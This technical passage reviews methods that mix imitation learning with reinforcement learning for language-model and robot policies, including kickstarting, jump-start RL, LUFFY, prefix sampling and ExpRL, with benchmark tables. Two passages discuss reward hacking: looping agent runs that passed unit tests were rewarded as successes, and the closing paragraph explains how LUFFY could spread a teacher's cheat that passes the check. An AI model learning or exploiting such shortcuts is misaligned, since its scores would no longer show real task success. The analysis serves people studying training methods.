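Reward can strengthen only what the learner does at least occasionally (the coverage problem again). A teacher's labels can introduce an action the learner would never choose, but only in situations that come up in the runs. If a teacher labelled only the ALFWorld SFT agent's own runs, it could demonstrate the last two steps in about 13% of them. This is a good reason to let the expert take some of the actions, as in DAgger's early rounds and in Lauffer and colleagues' method.

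Feedback can also strengthen an error if it marks the error as a success. Lauffer and colleagues found that some runs passed every unit test even though the agent had got stuck in a loop, for example by reading the same files over and over. Some of the problems were easy enough to solve anyway. The looping runs made up about 8% of the data for the smaller student and 4% for the larger one. Leaving them in cut the larger student's score from 40.0% to 36.4%. On SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, the smaller student's score fell from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it had scored before any of this training. Removing runs with three identical actions in a row, or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row, was enough to prevent the damage.

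A judge that shares the teacher's mistakes is harder to detect, because its overall accuracy can look normal. Suppose 10 of a teacher's 100 answers are wrong. A judge whose verdicts are wrong at random 10% of the time will catch about nine of the ten errors. A judge that shares the teacher's mistakes will also be 90% accurate, but it will accept all 100 answers, so reward based on its verdicts will reinforce all ten errors.

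*OPD Before RL* used Qwen models both as the teacher for the Qwen students and as the judge that supplied the reward, and didn't test whether the two shared errors. Using GPT-4o-mini for the final scores reduces the risk that shared errors inflated the results, but it couldn't change what the students had learned from the Qwen judge.

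## How imitation and reinforcement can be blended or phased

DAgger and on-policy distillation change what a learner imitates, but a trainer can also change when the imitation stops. In most of the experiments so far, it stopped all at once and nothing preserved the copied behaviour afterwards, as the collapse of Kadkol and Wong's learners showed. Imitating for longer is a risky remedy. Gradual schemes instead let the learner earn reward while the teacher still has some influence, then reduce that influence.

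### Two ways to fade out a teacher

Kickstarting, which Schmitt and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds an imitation term to the reinforcement learning loss:

$$L_k(\theta)=L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda_k\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The situations $s$ are ones the learner reaches through its own actions. The imitation weight $\lambda_k$ declines over training until the learner trains on reward alone.

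LINVIT and kickstarting put the two policies in opposite orders inside the KL term, which affects what the learner can try. LINVIT's penalty becomes infinite if the learner might take an action to which the language model assigns zero probability. In kickstarting, if the teacher always turns left and the learner does so half the time, the penalty is $\log 2$, or 0.69, whatever the learner does the rest of the time. The learner can therefore try a move its teacher never makes, and once $\lambda_k$ reaches zero, the teacher's mistakes no longer affect which policy is optimal.

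Jump-start reinforcement learning, which Uchendu and colleagues proposed in 2022, divides the episode instead of the loss. A guide takes the first $h$ steps and the learner takes the rest:

$$\pi(a\mid s_t)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{guide}}(a\mid s_t) & t\le h\\ \pi_\theta(a\mid s_t) & t>h.\end{cases}$$

Training starts with a large $h$ and lowers it in steps to zero, usually each time the learner is doing well enough. In the key-door-box puzzle, the guide would open the door and put down the key, and the learner would at first only have to fetch the box.

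In the ten-decision example, this approach replaces one very long search with ten short ones. Suppose the guide makes the right choice 80% of the time and the learner starts by choosing at random among four options. With the guide making the first nine decisions, one attempt in 30 succeeds, compared with one in a million for the learner alone. Once the learner has mastered the last decision, the guide makes only the first eight, and one attempt in 24 succeeds.

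If the guide never makes the right fifth decision, no attempt can succeed while it controls that decision, so a schedule that lowers $h$ only after successes will stall. If $h$ falls on a fixed timetable instead, the learner eventually makes the last six decisions alone and succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. That is slow, but still about 100 times as fast as starting from scratch, provided the timetable allows enough attempts at that stage.

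### Guiding a robot model without copying its weights

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, compared a single switch from imitation to reinforcement against guidance that fades during training. They used simulated tasks and OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot commands. Motion-planning software, not a language model, supplied the demonstrations. They froze the main model and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights.

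They first trained one adapter to imitate 2,000 demonstrations, then used it or its data in three ways. The direct method copied the adapter's weights and continued with PPO. The second method started PPO with a blank adapter and penalised it for diverging from the imitator, using the same KL term as kickstarting. The third also started blank, but added an imitation loss on the recorded demonstrations. In both guided methods, the weight of the extra term followed the schedule

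$$\beta(t)=\begin{cases}\beta_0 & t<100{,}000\\ \beta_0\left(1-\dfrac{t-100{,}000}{200{,}000}\right) & 100{,}000\le t<300{,}000\\ 0 & t\ge 300{,}000.\end{cases}$$

The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column covers unfamiliar conditions that require the robot to move differently.

| Training | PPO steps | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar, average | Unfamiliar, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
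| Imitation only | 0 | 82 | 62 | 46 |
| PPO alone | 1 million | 75 | 64 | 67 |
| PPO from copied weights | 1 million | 87 | 69 | 51 |
| PPO with demonstration loss | 1 million | 91 | 74 | 74 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 1 million | 93 | 77 | 79 |
| PPO alone | 2 million | 92 | 77 | 82 |

The KL penalty roughly halved the steps PPO needed. Copying the weights gave a strong start, but in the movement tests the learner ended up well behind PPO trained without extra demonstrations. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that an adapter that has already fitted the demonstrations is harder to change, which is consistent with the loss of plasticity in language models. However, the guided learners had blank adapters as well as guidance, so either could explain the difference. A run with copied weights and the KL penalty would separate the two effects.

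The strength of the guidance also mattered. With $\beta_0=0.1$ instead of 0.6, the KL method scored 68% on familiar tasks and 52% on unfamiliar ones, worse than PPO with no guidance. There is no obvious reason why weak guidance would do harm, and with only one or two training runs per setting, chance may account for some of the differences. Keeping the weight at 0.6 throughout gave 86% and 75%, which is some evidence for fading it out.

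### One demonstration among eight attempts

Most blended methods for language models change what goes into a GRPO group. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, in which the learner writes seven solutions to a problem and DeepSeek-R1 supplies the eighth. Each solution's score is its reward minus the group's average. R1's solution is always correct because the researchers discarded the wrong ones in advance. It scores 7/8 if all seven of the learner's attempts fail, 3/8 if four succeed, and zero if all succeed. Imitation therefore weakens on each problem as the learner gets better at solving it, without a preset schedule.

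The first version had a flaw. When the learner gives a demonstrated token a probability of $\pi$, SFT raises that token's score in proportion to $1-\pi$, so it pushes hardest on unfamiliar tokens. Unmodified LUFFY pushes in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)$, which almost ignores them, and the model's entropy collapsed. The researchers replaced $\pi$ in the objective with $f(\pi)=\pi/(\pi+0.1)$, which changes the push to

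$$\frac{0.1\,\pi(1-\pi)}{(\pi+0.1)^2}.$$

Before multiplication by the demonstration's score, the pushes are:

| Probability of the demonstrated token | SFT | LUFFY, unmodified | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

In the final version, a token with 1% probability gets a slightly larger update than one with 50% probability. Previously, its update was one twenty-fifth the size of the other token's.

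Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, use only the beginning of the demonstration. The learner continues from there, and the combined response takes one of the eight places. If the full demonstration has $|y^*|$ tokens, the prefix length is

$$L=\lfloor l\,|y^*|\rfloor,\qquad l\sim U(\text{low},\text{high}),$$

where "low" falls from "high" to nearly zero during training. This resembles jump-start learning, except that the guide never leaves. At the end, the average prefix is still half the maximum length.

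The prefix earns a positive score only if the learner's continuation does better than the group's average, so a good opening that the learner can't finish gets no credit. LUFFY, by contrast, rewards a demonstration whether or not the learner could have used any of it. The prefix method also trains only on the prefix tokens where the learner is most uncertain, to keep unfamiliar tokens from dominating the updates.

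In the researchers' tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prefix sampling averaged 51.8% on six sets of mathematics problems. LUFFY scored 50.1%, SFT followed by reinforcement learning 48.2%, and reinforcement learning alone 45.5%. Adding an SFT loss to the reinforcement learning loss gave 40.1%, worse than either method alone.

In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also train on both losses at once, but use the model's entropy to set their relative weights. The demonstrations contribute to both losses, and the learner's own samples contribute only to the reinforcement learning loss. In an early test, even training on a plain sum of the two losses was more efficient than switching from one to the other, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found. The outcome evidently depends on how a team balances and implements the losses, not just on whether it combines them.

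In the same study, the order of separate stages made a large difference. Reinforcement learning alone averaged 49.4% on five benchmarks. Adding SFT before it raised the average to 52.5%, while adding SFT after it lowered the average to 37.4%. Fu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning after SFT moved the model part of the way back towards the base model, which suggests that SFT had moved it too far away.

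### Two software bugs

These methods all appeared to beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that much of the apparent advantage came from comparing the methods with faulty versions of that sequence.

One bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, trainers often split the examples for each update into small batches and add up their gradients. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed used only the gradient from the first batch. With eight batches per update, seven-eighths of the examples would have no effect. The other bug was in OpenRLHF, which averaged the loss within each batch and then averaged those results across batches. If one batch has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the shorter batch counts nine times as much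 as each token in the longer one.

Fixing both bugs raised the average score after SFT from 48.3% to 54.0%, close to the 53.8% that Limozin and colleagues got from separate software. The optimiser bug caused most of the drop in score, but it didn't affect the mixed methods, which ran on different software. SRFT's baseline was also weakened by a learning rate one-tenth of what the other teams used.

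The next table compares the corrected sequence with five mixed methods trained on the same 46,000 problems. ReLIFT alternates between reinforcement learning and imitation of solutions to problems the model fails. HPT switches to imitation whenever all the model's attempts at a problem fail. Scores are averages in per cent.

| Method | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Other subjects, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Llama 8B |
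|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of GRPO | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of GRPO | 55.6 | 59.2 | not tested |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix sampling | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT, re-run | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY, re-run | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |

The benefit of a separate imitation stage is clearest in the Llama results. After SFT, the model began reinforcement learning with about 60% of the maximum reward. LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never exceeded 30%, so most of their own samples provided little learning signal. On the Qwen model, the shortened sequence also took fewer arithmetic operations, $3.63\times10^{19}$ compared with $6.65\times10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.76\times10^{19}$ for ReLIFT.

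In this comparison, SRFT scored 2.6 points higher on subjects other than mathematics. Limozin and colleagues re-ran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and their LUFFY run scored below the published 50.1%. They took the other scores from the original papers, which used a different prompt for Llama. But even the published mathematics scores are all below 57.0%, and the gap on Llama is so large that the prompt is unlikely to explain it.

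The published evidence for replacing the two stages with one therefore looks weak, at least for mathematics. None of the mixed-method papers tested whether blending would help a model that had already had a good imitation stage. The results don't contradict the robot study, which ran the guided and unguided learners in the same system and used a stronger imitation baseline than the published one.

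### Keeping alternatives open during imitation

If the two stages stay separate, the imitation stage can still do more to preserve alternatives. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, propose CurioSFT, in which the model learns from the demonstrations and from a less confident copy of itself. The copy follows the model slowly and divides its scores $z$ by a temperature $\tau$ above 1:

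$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(y)\ \propto\ e^{z(y)/\tau}.$$

At a temperature of 1.5, two words with probabilities of 90% and 10% move to 81% and 19%. Their order stays the same, and a nonsense word remains very unlikely. The usual entropy bonus instead pulls every word in the vocabulary towards the same probability.

The method adds most entropy where the model is already unsure. If the copy's entropy at a token is $H_t$, the target increase is

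$$\Delta_t=\frac{0.5}{1+e^{-2(H_t-1.2)}}.$$

A name or number with an entropy of 0.1 gets an increase of 0.05, while a word with an entropy of 2, which could take the solution in several directions, gets an increase of 0.42.

After GRPO, CurioSFT averaged 58.7% on mathematics, compared with 53.7% for ordinary SFT followed by GRPO. The corrected sequence reached 57.0% with the same model and training problems, which removes most of the gap. Differences in scoring may explain the rest. On the Minerva benchmark, the CurioSFT paper reports 49.5% for LUFFY, while LUFFY's published score is 37.5%. On the other five benchmarks, CurioSFT averages 59.4% and the corrected sequence 59.6%. The teams sampled answers differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives little reason to accept CurioSFT's imitation steps, which take 25% longer.

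PriFT, which Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, introduced, changes how much each demonstrated token counts. In its simpler version, the weight is the probability that the model gave the token before any fine-tuning:

$$L=-\sum_t \pi_0(y_t)\log\pi_\theta(y_t).$$

A second version keeps or drops whole tokens. It adds up the original probabilities of the demonstrated token and all tokens that were equally or less likely, and keeps the demonstrated token if the total is at least 50%. The model's most likely token always passes, even if its probability was only 30%.

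The token weights in the imitation loss have to come from the original model's probabilities. An earlier method, DFT, takes them from the model being trained, so a token that gains probability also gains weight, which raises its probability further. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, switching to the original model's probabilities raised pass@16 after imitation by 14.8 points.

PriFT plays down unfamiliar tokens, while LUFFY emphasises them. At the start of training, PriFT's simpler version updates the learner in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the probability the learner assigns to the token. LUFFY was designed to avoid this pattern. A low probability alone doesn't show whether a token is a teacher's mannerism, which is right to play down, or the first word of a method the learner lacks, which is right to emphasise.

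After reinforcement learning, the better PriFT version of Qwen3-8B averaged 47.7% accuracy with one attempt, compared with 42.7% for ordinary SFT. With 16 attempts, ordinary SFT scored higher, at 70.2% compared with 67.6%. The demonstrations suited this model badly, since ordinary SFT on them lowered its one-attempt accuracy from 29.9% to 23.2% before reinforcement learning. Part of PriFT's advantage may therefore come from learning less from them. The experiment did not include a version that skipped imitation, which would have settled this question.

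Another option is to show the learner several solutions to each problem. In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn a solution into symbols, rearrange it using rules such as $a(b+c)=ab+ac$, and check the result with a solver. A language model then writes it out in words, which could still introduce errors. After GRPO, the method scored highest for all three models on both benchmarks, but it led the best alternative by only 0.1 to 2.7 points. The paper also gives two scores, 76.95% and 75.06%, for what appears to be the same setting, a difference larger than most of the gains.

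Rearranging the arithmetic may be too small a change. Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a much larger gain by demonstrating two different methods, forward and backward reasoning.

### Marking work against the reference solution

A correct solution can also guide a learner that never sees it. In ExpRL, which Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *ExpRL*, introduced, the learner attempts a problem on its own and a language-model judge compares the attempt with a hidden reference solution. The judge gives a mark $\tilde s$ from 1 to 5, which becomes a reward of

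$$s=\frac{\tilde s-1}{4}.$$

An attempt that has the key idea but a mistake at the end might score 0.75, whereas checking only the final answer would give it 0. Another version gives the attempt a mark $s_t$ after each section $t$ and credits that section with the improvement, $s_t-s_{t-1}$. The first section instead gets $s_1-s_T$, its own mark minus the final one. This oddly penalises the opening of any attempt that later improves.

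The researchers applied this to mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 64 times in a row, then continued with GRPO on final answers alone. One-attempt accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Preparation | AIME 2026, before final GRPO | AIME 2026, after | HMMT 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the reference solutions | 5.7 | 30.3 | 20.1 |
| GRPO on final answers | 51.4 | 58.8 | 42.9 |
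| Self-distillation | 53.9 | 58.4 | 46.1 |
| ExpRL, one mark per attempt | 57.5 | 61.7 | 49.1 |
| ExpRL, marks by section | 57.5 | 63.4 | 48.1 |

The model scored 51.4% on AIME 2026 before this training, so imitating the reference solutions greatly reduced its accuracy, and later reinforcement learning recovered only part of the loss. This is compatible with the SFT results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B because the two setups differed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was a base model that learned from another language model's long solutions, whereas this model could already reason at length and its references were human-written solutions in a very different style.

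ExpRL depends on correct references. On mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter judge had an average error rate of 18% with the correct reference, 39% without a reference, and 50%, no better than chance, with a reference for a different problem. On programming problems, where running the code gives a better signal, a larger model scored 41.9% after ExpRL and 55.0% after ordinary GRPO.

The learner doesn't copy the reference solution's wording, but the judge still scores it on whether it uses the same techniques and strategy, so an equally valid but unusual method may score poorly at this stage. Jiang and colleagues describe a related method, SRL, that seems more prone to this problem because it rewards each step according to how closely that step matches an expert's.

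### Choosing between the schemes

The schemes differ most in what they require during reinforcement learning, and each targets a different inherited fault:

| Scheme | Required data | Live teacher? | Computing cost | Inherited bias it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | No | Low, since 50 steps of GRPO can be enough | None directly; reward has to correct the prior |
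| Kickstarting and the robot KL penalty | A trained teacher policy | Yes, until its weight reaches zero | Teacher's probabilities for each training batch | Teacher's errors, as its influence fades; weights that imitation has made hard to change |
| Jump-start learning | A guide that can act in the task | Yes, until the learner acts alone | Running the guide in each episode | Poor coverage of late stages |
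| LUFFY | Correct full solutions | No | Nearly twice that of SFT with 50 steps of GRPO | Missing methods on problems the learner fails |
| SRFT | Full solutions | No | Both losses throughout | Excessive change from a separate imitation stage |
| Prefix sampling | Correct full solutions | No | Same number of responses as GRPO | Poor openings; rigid copying of endings |
| CurioSFT | Full solutions | No, only a copy of the learner | 25% more time per imitation step | Overconfidence |
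| PriFT | Full solutions and the original model | No | One extra pass through the data | Unfamiliar habits of the teacher |
| Several solution paths | Solutions that software can rearrange and check | No | Rewriting and checking beforehand | Dependence on one path |
| ExpRL | Correct reference solutions | No, but a live judge | Judging every response, or every section | Copied wording and style |

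For a model that has already imitated too much, weight averaging takes less compute than repeating the imitation stage. On-policy distillation is an option when a strong teacher can respond to the learner's own text, and value warm start is an option when a control agent doesn't need to perform well at first.

None of these schemes reliably removes a shortcut that earns full reward. LUFFY could strengthen one, because a teacher's cheat that passes the check scores highest when all seven of the learner's own attempts fail. The learner would then copy the cheat most strongly on problems it can't yet solve without cheating.
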